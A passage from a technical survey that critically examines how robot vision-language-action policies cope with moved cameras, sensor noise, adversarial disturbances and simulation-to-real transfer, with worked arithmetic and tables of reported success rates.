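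The researchers used three synchronised cameras to make image pairs for a real arm, because they could not reset a real table and photograph exactly the same moment again. They recorded 70 demonstrations for each of three tasks: putting a battery in a box, closing a laptop and taking headphones off a stand. They then tested the policies from three camera placements that were not in the training data.

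| Camera placement | Without the term | With the term |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The three training placements | 80 of 90 | 79 of 90 |
| Further away | 20 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Rotated around the table | 17 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| Higher, looking down | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

Across the new placements, the total rose from 48 to 67 successes in 90 trials, a difference that chance would rarely produce. The gain was largest with the higher camera, although elevation was the only factor for which the consistency term hurt performance in simulation. Perhaps the real training cameras differed more in height than the simulated ones. Thirty trials per placement are too few to rank the gains with much confidence. The headphones remained difficult even with the consistency term (14 successes in 30 trials), partly because some views hide the thin headband, and agreement between views can't make up for that.

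### Estimating where the camera is

An ordinary VLA outputs movements in the robot's coordinates, so it has to learn implicitly how the image relates to the robot's base. *From Fixed to Free Cameras* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes CamVLA, a model that predicts the movement as seen from the camera, for instance 5 cm towards the left of the image, and separately predicts the camera's pose relative to the robot's base. Using this pose, a fixed calculation then converts the movement into the robot's coordinates.

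If a point has coordinates p relative to the camera, its coordinates relative to the robot are Rp + τ, where R is a rotation and τ a displacement. A movement is the difference between two points, so the displacement cancels:

(Rp₁ + τ) − (Rp₀ + τ) = R(p₁ − p₀).

Errors in the camera's estimated position therefore don't affect the movement, but errors in its estimated rotation do. If the rotation is wrong by 9.4°, a planned movement of 10 cm ends up to 1.6 cm off target. The policy can correct this when it receives new images, which in the real-robot tests happened about every two seconds.

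Li, Jiang and colleagues trained policies in simulation with cameras placed every 15° around the robot, then tested them on views in between. CamVLA raised the average success rate of π0 from 33.2 to 51.4%, and that of GR00T N1.7, an NVIDIA policy, from 28.4 to 38.4%. But every test view was within 5° of a training view, and most of the advantage also appeared at the training views. At the better of the two neighbouring training views, π0 succeeded in 36.5% of rollouts and CamVLA in 54.4%. Both success rates were about 3 points lower at the unseen views. CamVLA seems to help here mainly by learning more from demonstrations filmed from many angles.

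In the real-robot test, the researchers collected demonstrations from five calibrated cameras, then rotated three of the cameras around the robot by up to 15°. Each success rate below comes from 300 rollouts over five household tasks.

| Camera rotated by | π0 | π0 with CamVLA | Error in the estimated rotation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0° | 63.3% | 79.0% | 2.5° |
| 5° | 53.3% | 68.0% | 4.7° |
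| 10° | 39.3% | 55.3% | 6.0° |
| 15° | 16.0% | 29.3% | 9.4° |

CamVLA is better in every row, but it isn't clearly less sensitive to camera movement. Rotating the camera by 15° lowers π0's success rate by 47 points and CamVLA's by 50. CamVLA does keep a larger share of its original successes, 37% against 25% for π0.

CamVLA's pose estimates are also less accurate than they look. Assuming the camera had not moved would give errors of 5, 10 and 15° in the last three rows. CamVLA's estimate is barely better than this for the 5° rotation, and it removes just over a third of the error for the 15° rotation.

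The researchers argue that the policy can tolerate errors of this size. In simulation, random rotation errors of 5° lowered success only from 64.0% to 58.7%. But the researchers drew a new error each time the policy planned a movement, so the errors would have partly cancelled out over a rollout. A displaced camera probably causes a steadier error in one direction, which is harder to correct.

Exact camera calibration would solve only part of the problem. A version of CamVLA that received the true camera pose succeeded in 52.3% of simulated rollouts when the training cameras were 15° apart, but in only 26.3% when they were 45° apart. Because the pose was correct in both cases, the drop presumably came from the unfamiliar look of the scene.

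Li, Jiang and colleagues also show pictures of the robot working while a person moves the camera by hand. This is closer to some real uses than any fixed-camera test, but they give no success rate for it. Like Huang and colleagues, they leave out the wrist camera so that the policy can't rely on an unchanged view.

### Adjusting the visual features

Li, Zhang and colleagues repair the policy after the camera has moved. They take one human demonstration per task from the new viewpoint and use it to adjust how π0.5 encodes images. The encoder describes an image by a set of feature vectors, each with 2,048 numbers. The smallest version of the method learns a scale factor and an offset for each of these numbers,

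F′ = (1 + γ)F + β,

and applies the same values to every vector in the image. These 4,096 parameters raised success from new camera positions from 48.5 to 87.1%. A larger version, with 4.7 million parameters inside the encoder, reached 90.8%. A standard fine-tuning method that trains 467 million parameters reached 90.3%, so the larger version's real advantage is its size.

The researchers conclude that camera changes mainly disrupt the visual representation and that the rest of the policy retains the skills needed for the tasks. I find the second claim convincing, since 4,096 numbers can hardly encode 40 new skills. The first is less certain, because a correction in one part of a network can compensate for a weakness in another, and the researchers didn't try an equally small adjustment to the part that generates actions.

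The supplement to *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think* also gives a mathematical justification, but it proves too little. According to the theorem, the policy will behave much as it did before if the correction brings the new features close to the average feature vector from the old camera. Setting γ to −1 and β to that average meets this condition exactly, but the policy would then receive the same features for every image and could not locate anything in the scene.

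The adapted policy's 90.8% also measures something different from the retrained OpenVLA-OFT's 65.2% on the same camera positions. The adapted policy had a demonstration from the new viewpoint, while the retrained one had none. Both experiments are useful, but only the retrained policy faced an unexpected camera change. The adapted policy also kept its wrist view, which may have contributed to its success.

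The researchers adapted π0.5 to a new external viewpoint on a real Franka arm with one demonstration and tested it on five tasks, including stacking blocks and closing a microwave. They report consistent success but give no counts, so the simulated results are the main evidence.

### A randomly placed camera near the ceiling

In *Robot Navigation and Obstacle Avoidance from Randomly Positioned External Cameras*, Steinmetz, Bottega and colleagues (2026) simulate a robot that drives around a room and avoids obstacles using an external camera 2.7 to 2.9 m above the floor. For each episode, the simulator places the camera anywhere within a 4 × 1.6 m area and aims it roughly at the centre of the room. One network maps the obstacles from the image, the camera's approximate pose and the room's dimensions, and a separate controller uses the map to steer.

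With one or two external cameras, the robot reached its goal in 92.3 to 95.1% of episodes, depending on the controller and the number of cameras, compared with 83.9% for a policy with a camera on the robot. The comparison somewhat favours the external-camera setup, which has larger images, the robot's exact position and a map network trained on 80,000 labelled snapshots. A policy that learned by trial and error from a fixed external camera's images alone succeeded in 24.7% of episodes, about the same as one with no camera.

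Steinmetz and colleagues also moved the camera past its training range. They measured the map's accuracy by dividing the area where predicted and true obstacles overlap by the total area they cover together. During training, the camera stayed within 2 m either side of the room's centre. The score was 0.88 at 2.5 m but fell to 0.48 at 3 m. In a room 6 m wide, 3 m from the centre is the wall, where people often mount cameras.

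The success rates from random camera placement inside the training range don't show this drop. For a policy trained on camera changes, a sweep is most informative when it continues past the training range and shows where performance drops.

Errors in the reported camera pose mattered much less. With errors of about 30 cm along each axis and 20° in rotation, the map score fell only from 0.91 to 0.87. A network that received no camera pose scored 0.59. All these tests were in simulation, and success fell to 77.2% in realistic rooms with unfamiliar furniture.

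### What each remedy needs in use

| Remedy | Before deployment | After the external camera moves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retraining on generated views | Simulated copies of the tasks and many demonstrations | Nothing, within the trained range |
| Agreement between views | Re-rendered scenes or synchronised cameras | Nothing |
| CamVLA | Demonstrations from several calibrated cameras | Nothing |
| Feature adaptation | A policy that already works with the old camera | One demonstration per task and a short training run |
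| Obstacle map for navigation | Labelled snapshots of many rooms | Approximate camera pose, plus the robot's position and the room's size |

Policies that take exact camera extrinsics as an input, like some of those in *Do You Know Where Your Camera Is?*, need a new calibration every time the camera moves. This is reasonable when a technician deliberately remounts the camera. Feature adaptation also suits that situation, although a robot with 40 tasks would need 40 new demonstrations. Neither method helps when someone knocks the camera without noticing. The policy must already tolerate the change in that case, so the first three remedies in the table are more suitable.

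On current evidence, varied camera views in training are the best starting point, with a consistency term as an easy addition where matched pairs are available. But all the robot-arm tests here either remove the wrist camera or leave it on its mount, so none of them tests a remedy for a displaced wrist camera, which RoboLab's results suggest can do more harm than a displaced external one.

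## Sensor noise, and random against worst-case testing

Sensor noise degrades the image itself, whereas displacing a camera changes only the viewpoint. Noise can affect the wrist camera as easily as the external one.

### How a camera produces noise

Each pixel of a camera counts photons during the exposure. Even under a perfectly steady lamp the count varies by chance, and if the average count is N, the typical variation is √N. The electronics add a second error when they read out the count. If r is the typical size of this readout error, in the same unit, the total noise is

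σ = √( N + r² ).

The ratio of noise to signal is therefore highest in the dark. With r = 3, it is 1% for a pixel that collects 10,000 photons, 10% for one that collects 100, and 44% for one that collects 10. Raising the camera's gain brightens a dark image but amplifies this noise too.

A longer exposure collects more photons, but anything that moves during the exposure is smeared. An object moving sideways at v metres per second, Z metres from the camera, smears over f · v · T / Z pixels during an exposure of T seconds. With the focal length used earlier, f = 600, and an exposure of 20 milliseconds, an object moving at half a metre per second smears over 6 pixels at a distance of 1 m, and over 30 pixels when seen by a wrist camera 20 cm away. Compression then discards fine detail and can leave visible blocks.

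| Source | Effect on the image | Usual imitation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Photon counts | Random variation that grows with brightness | Shot noise |
| Readout | Random variation of equal size everywhere | Gaussian noise |
| Wrong exposure | Image too dark or too bright | Brightness change |
| Movement during exposure | Smear in one direction | Motion blur |
| Compression | Blocks and lost detail | JPEG compression |

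Gaussian noise is the most common choice, although it is equally strong in dark and bright pixels. This simplification may have little effect on success rates. In one set of LIBERO tests in *StableVLA* (2026), the average success rate over the four suites was 90% with clean images. It fell to 79, 60 and 34% with Gaussian noise at severity levels 3, 4 and 5, and to 78, 53 and 35% with shot noise at the same levels. Success rates differed far more between task suites than between the two kinds of noise. With Gaussian noise at level 5, the success rate was 83.0% on the Object suite and 3.4% on the Long suite.

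### What LIBERO-Plus calls sensor noise

LIBERO-Plus counts its blurs and fog as sensor noise, but they add no photon or readout noise, and fog is in the air, not in the sensor. The supplement by Fei and colleagues gives these settings for the mildest and strongest of the five levels.

| Corruption | Mildest | Strongest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Motion blur | Radius 5, spread 2 pixels | Radius 35, spread 20 pixels |
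| Gaussian blur | Spread 1 pixel | Spread 10 pixels |
| Zoom blur | Enlargement up to 1.11 times | Enlargement up to 1.56 times |
| Fog | Density 0.5 | Density 5.0, with slower decay |
| Glass blur | Pixels displaced by 1 | Pixels displaced by 5 |

The strongest blur settings are severe. A Gaussian blur with a spread of 10 pixels turns a sharp edge into a ramp about 26 pixels wide, a tenth of the width of a 256-pixel image. Shrinking the 640-pixel camera image to 256 pixels reduces the focal length f to 240 pixels. At a distance of 1 m, a 20-pixel motion blur would then require an object moving at more than 4 m/s, much faster than a robot arm normally moves near a table. A wrist camera 20 cm from the table would need to move at only 0.8 m/s to produce the same blur.

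The wrist camera probably explains about half of the gap between OpenVLA-OFT's 76.7% under these corruptions and UniVLA's 25.3%. Among the models Fei and colleagues tested, the five that receive a wrist view score between 74 and 79%. The other five, including UniVLA, which appears to work from a single image, score between 12 and 51%. If the corruption doesn't also affect the wrist image, the high scores partly measure how well a policy manages with one clean view.

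A good score on blur and fog is also weak evidence that a model can handle grainy images. π0 has the best noise score of the ten models, but it does badly with random pixel noise in the next study.

### RobustVLA: 17 disturbances

In *RobustVLA*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) disturb the policy's actions, instructions and environment as well as its images. The actions get noise, a constant bias, sudden spikes and flips to extreme values. The images get Gaussian noise, dead pixels, blur, colour changes, rotations of up to 20° and shifts of up to 15% of the image size. The simulator adds three irrelevant objects, changes the light every three steps, or pushes the arm with a force of 200 newtons, roughly the weight of 20 kg. The instructions are reworded with synonyms or new sentence structures, or have distracting text added.

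The corruptions vary widely in severity. The Gaussian image noise has a spread of 70 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. If this noise came only from random variation in photon counts, a mid-grey pixel would have collected about three photons. The "motion blur" is a symmetrical blur with a spread of one pixel, which matches the mildest Gaussian blur in LIBERO-Plus. π0 succeeds in 93.7% of rollouts under this blur, 51.4% under the Gaussian noise and 20.8% when a tenth of the pixels are dead.

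Guo and colleagues conclude that actions are the most fragile part of the system. They compare disturbances as percentages of the largest allowed value, but a viewer would barely notice 5% noise in an image, while a 5% error in every movement displaces the arm. Their numbers for action noise are also hard to reconcile. π0 reportedly fails completely when the noise reaches 0.1, yet succeeds in 31.4% of rollouts with Gaussian action noise of 0.3. One of these settings is probably a misprint or uses a different scale.

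### Training against the worst disturbance

Their remedy, also called RobustVLA, starts from the flow-matching loss described in the previous section. Write ℓ(o, a) for the loss on an observation o (images and instruction) and a demonstrated action sequence a. RobustVLA minimises

ℓ(o, a) + max ℓ(o, a + δ) + max ℓ(ω(o) + η, a).

The first term is the ordinary training loss. In the second, δ is the change to the action that raises the loss most, limited to 0.03 in each component. The third keeps the correct action but alters the observation, first with a disturbance ω such as dead pixels and then with an image change η of at most 8 brightness levels out of 255. All three terms have equal weight. To find δ and η, the program takes three steps in the direction that increases the loss fastest.

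The program also has to decide which disturbance ω to practise. It treats this as a gambler's choice between slot machines with unknown payouts. After n training steps, it picks the disturbance with the highest value of

R + √( log n / m ),

where R is how much that disturbance has recently raised the loss and m is how often the program has already chosen it. Harmful disturbances get the most practice, but a neglected one eventually gets another turn.

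The table gives average success rates in per cent on LIBERO. "Random training" is a version of π0 trained with randomly chosen disturbances to its inputs.

| Disturbance | π0 | Random training | RobustVLA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 96.0 | 94.8 | 95.5 |
| Actions (5 kinds) | 44.5 | 44.3 | 53.3 |
| Images (6) | 62.6 | 69.9 | 90.0 |
| Environment (3) | 74.8 | 67.2 | 76.9 |
| Instructions (3) | 80.9 | 69.3 | 88.5 |
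| All 17 | 62.6 | 61.8 | 76.6 |

RobustVLA gains 14 points overall and loses almost nothing on clean inputs. Nearly half of the gain comes from two disturbances, Gaussian noise and dead pixels. The improvement is smaller when actions are disturbed, which makes sense because a faulty movement takes the arm to positions that never appear in the demonstrations, and changing the target actions in a fixed dataset can't teach the policy to recover from there.

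Guo and colleagues suggest that training against one kind of disturbance also protects against others, but the evidence is mixed. Each term mostly helps with its own kind of disturbance. Without the input term, success with dead pixels still rises from 20.8 to 40.8%, but the average over all six image disturbances is 62.0%, slightly below plain π0. Without the output term, average success under action disturbances rises from 44.5 to 48.5%.

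Random training did surprisingly badly: it helped with images but hurt the policy's response to reworded instructions. RobustVLA averages 69.3% without its method for choosing disturbances, so that method matters. But one weak random variant doesn't show that random training fails in general, and retraining on generated LIBERO-Plus views produced large gains.

On a real arm with an external and a wrist camera, each policy was trained with 25 demonstrations per task. All the policies succeeded every time without disturbances. With disturbances, RobustVLA's success rate was 65.6 percentage points above the best alternative. Part of that advantage reflects how little data π0 had. On one task, raising the number of demonstrations from 25 to 100 increased π0's success rate under disturbance from 37.5% to 65.0%, and RobustVLA's from 92.5% to 95.0%. These percentages are consistent with 40 trials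 each, in which case the 95% intervals with 100 demonstrations would be 50 to 78% for π0 and 84 to 99% for RobustVLA, which don't overlap.

However, in the real-robot trials, Guo and colleagues added the same artificial disturbances to the camera images as in simulation, so the trials did not test real image noise. The lighting change, extra objects and disturbed motor calibration were physical. They left out the pushes because these could damage the robot.

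Another network can also clean the images before they reach the policy, which then doesn't need to change. *Improving Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Models by Restoring Corrupted Visual Inputs* (2026) takes this approach. It found that corrupted images can lower the success rates of π0.5 and a smaller model, SmolVLA, from 90% to as little as 2%.

### Average success and worst-case success

RobustVLA trains against the worst disturbance it can find, but its 76.6% is an average. With S(ξ) again the success rate under conditions ξ, a random test estimates

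average success = E[ S(ξ) ], with ξ drawn from p(ξ).

A worst-case test looks for

worst-case success = min S(ξ), over all ξ in a set Ω.

Ω contains every disturbance the test allows, such as all image changes of at most 8 brightness levels per pixel. It needs a bound because otherwise the worst disturbance would black out every image, and every policy would score zero.

Training against an approximate worst case doesn't guarantee a good worst-case success rate. Three steps may not find the most harmful disturbance, and the training loss is only a proxy for failure. Guo and colleagues justify this proxy by reporting a correlation of −0.95 between the loss and the success rate under action noise. The success rates they quote match those of four versions of the policy listed elsewhere in the paper, so the correlation was probably calculated from four data points.

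Average and worst-case success can differ enormously. Suppose a policy fails only when the lamp angle, the camera height and the target position all fall in the worst tenth of their ranges. If the simulator draws them independently, this happens in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of draws. Average success is 99.9% and worst-case success is zero. The chance that 1,000 random draws all miss the failure region is

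0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

So more than a third of such tests would end with a perfect score. A test needs about 3,000 draws for a 95% chance of hitting the region at least once. A robot that makes 5,000 picks a day under the same distribution would hit it about five times daily.

The worst-case score can't replace the average, though, because it doesn't measure how often a policy fails. It can't rank two policies that both score zero, even if one fails only in a small, unusual part of Ω and the other fails everywhere.

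### Searching for failures

In *VLATest*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested robot policies with fuzzing, a software-testing method that feeds a program large numbers of generated inputs. They generated 18,604 scenes by varying ten properties, including the objects, light intensity and camera pose, and ran seven models. On average, a model succeeded again in 61.3% of the scenes it had completed in the standard setting after the light changed, and in 34.0% after the camera moved. Some of this decline may be due to selection, because a policy that succeeds half the time by luck would fail in about half of its completed scenes on a second attempt, even if nothing had changed.

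VLATest draws its scenes at random, so the arithmetic above applies to it. Wang and colleagues call their tests sufficient because the target positions in 1,000 scenes per task covered every part of the table. But this measure leaves out the light, the camera and all combinations of settings, so 1,000 scenes could cover the whole table and still miss a 0.1% failure region.

Later methods use the results of earlier rollouts to choose the next scene. *FATE-VLA* (Kanwal, Valle and colleagues, 2026) begins with scenes that differ as much as possible from those already tested. Once the policy has succeeded in some scenes and failed in others, the program trains a small classifier to predict failure from the object's type, position and orientation. In the most successful version for the NVIDIA policy GR00T N1.6, it sorts new candidate scenes by how different they are from earlier ones and runs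 the first in which the classifier predicts the policy will fail. It then retrains the classifier and repeats, up to 200 scenes.

GR00T N1.6 failed in 35.6% of random scenes and 65.3% of guided ones, or about 71 and 131 failures per run. For π0, the failure rate rose from 54.0% to 73.7%. Choosing varied scenes without the classifier barely raised the failure rate. The abstract describes the GR00T result as a fall in success rate from 64.4% to 34.7%, which is misleading because the policy was the same and only the mix of scenes changed. The additional failures were not especially new, since the share of the workspace in which failures occurred rose only from 78.2% to 83.0%.

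This search was fairly easy, since a third or more of random scenes already failed. Searching is most useful when failures are rare, but the classifier can't learn until it has seen a failure. If only 0.1% of scenes failed, a sample of 200 random scenes would contain no failures about 82% of the time.

*VoxelSBFL* (2026) divides the starting positions of an object into a 25 × 25 grid and favours failures within each region, which makes the search less likely to keep producing the same failure. *Eva-VLA* (2025) keeps a distribution of disturbances, such as moved objects, changed lighting and printed patterns, and gradually shifts it towards the most harmful ones. The method uses only the policy's behaviour, so it also works when the policy's weights are secret.

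A guided search doesn't estimate how often a robot will fail in use, because it picks hard scenes on purpose. If the program draws scenes from a known distribution q(ξ), a correction is possible. Write F(ξ) for the failure rate, 1 − S(ξ). Then

average failure rate = E[ F(ξ) · p(ξ) / q(ξ) ], with ξ drawn from q(ξ),

provided that q gives some probability to every kind of failure that p can produce. If a search spends half its rollouts in the 0.1% region, each failure there counts for 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. With 500 failures in 1,000 rollouts, the estimate is again 0.1%. FATE-VLA always runs the top-ranked candidate, so it has no simple q(ξ) to correct with. Failures found by any search also need several reruns to rule out bad luck.

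### Deliberate interference

Worst-case testing is more appropriate when someone interferes with a robot on purpose, because an attacker doesn't choose disturbances at random. *Phantom Menace* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, AAAI 2026) reports tests of physical interference with cameras and microphones, using OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0-FAST in simulation and on a real arm. Strong interference often caused failure, especially in long tasks. OpenVLA was the most vulnerable to camera interference, and the models with several camera views were less affected. On the real arm, the consequences included dropped objects and collisions.

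Lu and colleagues see strong agreement between simulation and reality. Interference causes failures in both, but the failure rates agree poorly, and simulation made π0-FAST look much safer than it was. With camera interference, it failed all 60 real trials but succeeded in at least 36% of simulated rollouts on every suite, even at the strongest level.

Training on disturbed images helped at medium strength, most of all for OpenVLA, but reduced performance on clean images by about 3%. The researchers trained and tested on the same six kinds of camera interference, although they describe the result as robustness to unfamiliar disturbances. OpenVLA still failed most of the time under some of the six.

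### Faults that last

Most artificial noise is new in every image, which makes it relatively easy for a policy to tolerate. If each image causes an independent error of 1 cm, the average over 25 images is off by only about 0.2 cm. When a sensor drifts, every image has nearly the same error, and averaging doesn't help. Constant errors can be much more harmful than random ones, as in RobustVLA's action tests, where π0 succeeded in 63.5% of rollouts with random errors of up to 0.04 in each movement, but in only 23.0% with a constant error of 0.03. Dirt on a lens also persists, hiding the same part of the image until someone cleans the lens.

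Timing faults can cause errors even when every image is sharp. If the images arrive 150 milliseconds late, an object moving at 20 cm per second is 3 cm from where the images show it, twice the margin of the gripper in the earlier example. Dropped frames have a similar effect, because a policy that performs 16 actions between images has to perform 32 if one set of images goes missing.

Faults can also affect several sensors at once. If two cameras each fail in 1% of rollouts, independently of each other, both fail together in one rollout in 10,000. If they share a faulty cable or power supply, both could fail together in one rollout in 100. MolmoSpaces covers one camera at a time, so the policy still has the other view.

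## Which randomised factors help on a real robot: a study with 10,000 trials

Developers who train a policy in simulation have to choose which factors to randomise. Simulated tests are an unreliable guide, because randomising a factor can raise the policy's score in a simulator without helping it on a real robot. Comparing the factors on real hardware takes a separately trained policy for each one and a lot of robot time, so many studies randomise them all at once.

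Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) randomised all their factors at once in *RoboTwin 2.0*. Their simulator has 50 tasks for two-armed robots and can vary the clutter, lighting, background, table height and wording of the instruction. On a real robot, they compared a policy trained on ten real demonstrations with one that also learned from 1,000 randomised simulated ones. In cluttered scenes with new backgrounds, the extra data raised success from 9.0% to 42.0%. This is the 367% relative improvement given in the abstract, but it was the largest gain among four test conditions, and the average gain was 24.4 percentage points. The extra data increased both the number of demonstrations and their variety, so the result can't show how much the randomisation helped or which factors mattered.

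Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Dexterous Manipulation*, used the same simulator to separate the effects of the randomised factors. They trained OpenVLA-OFT only on simulated data, with 100 demonstrations for each task and training setting. The robot has two arms and one forward-facing camera. Its five tasks are pressing a bell, putting a cup on a coaster, striking a block with a hammer, stacking two bowls and picking up two bottles at once.

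| Factor | What varies in training |
| --- | --- |
| Background | Wall and table textures, from a library of 11,000 |
| Distractors | Irrelevant objects on the table |
| Lighting | Colour, type, brightness and position of the lights |
| Camera position | Shift of up to 1 cm |
| Table height | Up to 3 cm higher or lower |

The simulated tests vary the same five factors one at a time, with values the policy has not seen. The real tests start from a base scene with a white background, familiar objects and no clutter. Jin and colleagues then change the tablecloth, the lighting, the objects or the number of distractors, and repeat each test with the objects in four positions (eight for the cup). They never deliberately move the real camera or change the table's height.

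Each policy was tested in 260 trials on a real robot, or 520 for the cup task. The paper reports a total of more than 10,000 trials, but the counts in its appendix imply nearly 30,000.

### The same ranking in simulation and on the robot

The table gives average success over the five tasks, in per cent.

| Randomised in training | Simulation | Real robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 19.4 | 7.2 |
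| Distractors | 21.8 | 8.4 |
| Lighting | 26.0 | 12.9 |
| Background | 27.4 | 15.4 |
| Camera position | 32.6 | 20.8 |
| Table height | 38.6 | 26.6 |
| Height, camera and distractors | 39.6 | 28.4 |
| Height, camera and lighting | 44.8 | 30.8 |
| Height, camera and background | 46.2 | 34.2 |
| All five | 52.8 | 37.8 |

The ten settings rank in the same order in both columns, so the simulator would have been a good guide here for choosing between training settings. It overestimated real performance by 11 to 15 points in every row. This may be partly because the tests differed, since the real ones include unfamiliar objects.

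Although the average gap is steady, it differs greatly between tasks. With all five factors randomised, simulation overstates success by 2 points for the bowls, 3 for the cup and 4 for the bell, but by 28 for the bottles and 38 for the hammer.

On the hammer task, the policy trained with all factors succeeds in 49% of simulated rollouts and 11.5% of real trials. Randomisation added 32 percentage points in simulation and 11.5 on the robot, where the policy trained on clean scenes failed all 260 trials. Distractors explain part of the shortfall, because the ten policies never struck the block in 600 attempts with distractors on the table. But the best policy also succeeded in only 3 of 20 trials in the base scene (95% interval 5 to 36%), so even the easiest real condition looks harder than the simulated test.

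Small errors may matter more in tool use. If the robot holds a hammer at a slightly wrong angle, the head ends up in the wrong place, and the policy's only view of this comes from one front camera. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern in *AffordSim* with other policies trained entirely in simulation. On a real arm, these policies succeeded in 30% of placing trials and 25% of pouring trials, but only 10% of trials that involved hanging something up.

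### Why varying the table height helps when the table stays put

Table height is the most useful single factor to randomise, although it doesn't vary in the real tests. The table below, which adds up the appendix's counts by test condition, helps to explain this. It gives real success in per cent over all five tasks, with the cup task counting double because it had twice as many trials.

| Randomised in training | Base scene | New background | New lighting | Distractors | New objects |
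| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 12 | 6 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Distractors | 13 | 6 | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| Lighting | 22 | 11 | 17 | 6 | 11 |
| Background | 23 | 17 | 17 | 8 | 14 |
| Camera position | 34 | 17 | 26 | 13 | 22 |
| Table height | 42 | 24 | 32 | 15 | 29 |
| All five | 51 | 38 | 45 | 25 | 41 |

The policy trained without randomisation fails even in the unchanged base scene, so its main problem is the ordinary difference between simulator and robot. Varying the table height during training helps a lot with this. On the bell task, it raises success in the base scene from 1 in 20 to 14 in 20.

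A likely cause is imperfect calibration. Nobody places a real camera exactly where the simulated one is, and under the fixed pixel rule from the first section, a 1 cm error in its position shifts a reach by 1 cm. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 study of policies trained in simulation, describes calibrating the real camera with printed markers, refining the match by eye, and then slightly randomising the camera's pose and focal length to cover the remaining error.

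Varying the table height also changes the movements in the demonstrations. With a fixed table, a policy can learn to always lower the hand to the same height. If the table height varies, the policy has to infer from the image how far to lower the hand. Shifting the camera or changing the background does not alter the correct movement.

The benefits of the two spatial factors, height and camera, seem to overlap. Randomising both together with distractors gives 28.4%, barely above the 26.6% for height alone. Jin and colleagues did not test height and camera together without a third factor, so the distractors may also have cancelled some of the benefit. The bell results for the three-factor settings may also be unreliable. Their counts in the appendix are identical to those for the bottles and contradict the main table, probably because of a copying error.

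Randomising appearance does protect a policy against the kind of disturbance it was trained on. With distractors on the table, the policy trained with distractors keeps about two thirds of its base success rate, while the one trained with varied heights keeps just over a third. The distractor-trained policy still scores lower because its base rate is 13%, compared with 42% for the other. A laboratory with a better-calibrated simulator might therefore gain less from spatial randomisation and relatively more from varied appearance. Measuring the real table and camera, copying the values into the simulator and retraining the clean policy would show how much of the effect is due to calibration error.

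### Redrawing the scene at every frame

In the results so far, the simulator draws the settings once per episode. Jin and colleagues also tried redrawing them at every simulation step, so the wall might be brick in one image and blue in the next. They did this only for the background, lighting and camera position. Changing the table height or moving the distractors during an episode would disrupt the movement itself.

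| Factor | Real success, drawn per episode | Real success, drawn per frame |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Camera position | 20.8% | 26.7% |
| Background | 15.4% | 21.0% |
| Lighting | 12.9% | 13.7% |

Jin and colleagues think randomising at every frame makes the policy attend to the objects that matter for the task, because it can no longer rely on the background. A simpler explanation is that the policy sees many more variations. With 100 demonstrations, drawing the camera position once per episode gives only 100 positions. The cup task takes 174 steps on average, so redrawing at each step gives up to 17,400.

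If the advantage of frame-wise randomisation comes from the number of draws, it should shrink with more demonstrations. The study didn't test this, and 100 demonstrations is a small dataset. *ARSTAG* (2026), which trains a policy to pick up a screw in randomised scenes, reports simulated success of 7.5% with 100 demonstrations and 62.5% with 1,000. The ranking of the factors could also change with that much data.

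A real camera doesn't jump by a centimetre between images. Training with such jumps probably doesn't harm OpenVLA-OFT, since it chooses its actions from the current image, instruction and joint readings and has no record of earlier images. The same training could confuse a policy that compares successive images to track motion.

### Rendering quality and distorted physics

Jin and colleagues next kept all five factors randomised and changed the quality of the simulator. The low visual setting has no ray tracing, which calculates shadows and reflections by following light through the scene. The medium setting adds ray tracing, and the high setting uses eight times as many light samples per pixel, allows longer light paths and removes the remaining graininess. In a further test, they kept the high visual quality but distorted the physics by cutting gravity from 9.81 to 0.05 m/s², reducing friction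 from 0.5 to 0.001 and making collisions bouncier.

| Simulator used for training | Hammer | Bowls | Bottles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low visual quality | 0.0% | 41.9% | 6.2% |
| Medium visual quality | 7.7% | 55.0% | 19.2% |
| High visual quality | 11.5% | 63.1% | 23.8% |
| High visual quality, distorted physics | 2.7% | 59.2% | 11.9% |

On the real robot, average success across these three tasks rises by about 11 percentage points from low to medium rendering quality and by another 5 or 6 from medium to high. The paper calls the second gain "marginal", which understates it. Whether it is worth the extra rendering time depends on the task.

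The paper also concludes that visual realism matters more than physical realism. This holds for stacking bowls, where distorted physics lowers success by 4 points and low visual quality lowers it by 21. But distorted physics eliminates about three quarters of the successes with the hammer and half of those with the bottles. Simulation also overstated real success most on these tasks, which suggests that errors in simulated contact contribute to the gap between simulated and real results.

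The physics test is less extreme than it looks in one respect. To hold an object of mass m still between two fingers, each finger has to press with a force of at least

mg / 2μ,

where g is gravity and μ is the friction coefficient. With normal settings this is 9.81m, and with the distorted ones it is 25m, or about 2.5 times as much. Gravity is 196 times weaker and friction 500 times weaker, so the two changes largely cancel out while the object is at rest. They don't cancel when the arm accelerates the object. Varying friction and gravity separately, within plausible limits, would be a better test of how accurate the physics needs to be.

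### Practice instead of imitation

A policy trained only on successful demonstrations has seen few mistakes, so a small error can take it into situations where it makes a bigger one. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives these compounding errors as a reason imitation generalises poorly. In reinforcement learning, the policy instead attempts the task and adjusts its behaviour according to the outcome.

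Jin and colleagues start from a policy trained by imitation and let it make eight attempts per prompt. If attempt i earns a reward Rᵢ, the training signal is

Aᵢ = ( Rᵢ − mean of R ) / standard deviation of R.

Suppose two of the eight attempts succeed and get a reward of 1, while the others get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the successes get a signal of +1.73 and the failures −0.58. Training makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failures less likely. The program discards the group when all eight attempts have the same outcome, because there is nothing to compare.

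| Training | Simulation | Real robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation in clean scenes | 18.4% | 5.6% |
| With reinforcement learning in clean scenes | 53.4% | 33.4% |
| With reinforcement learning in randomised scenes | 70.8% | 42.8% |

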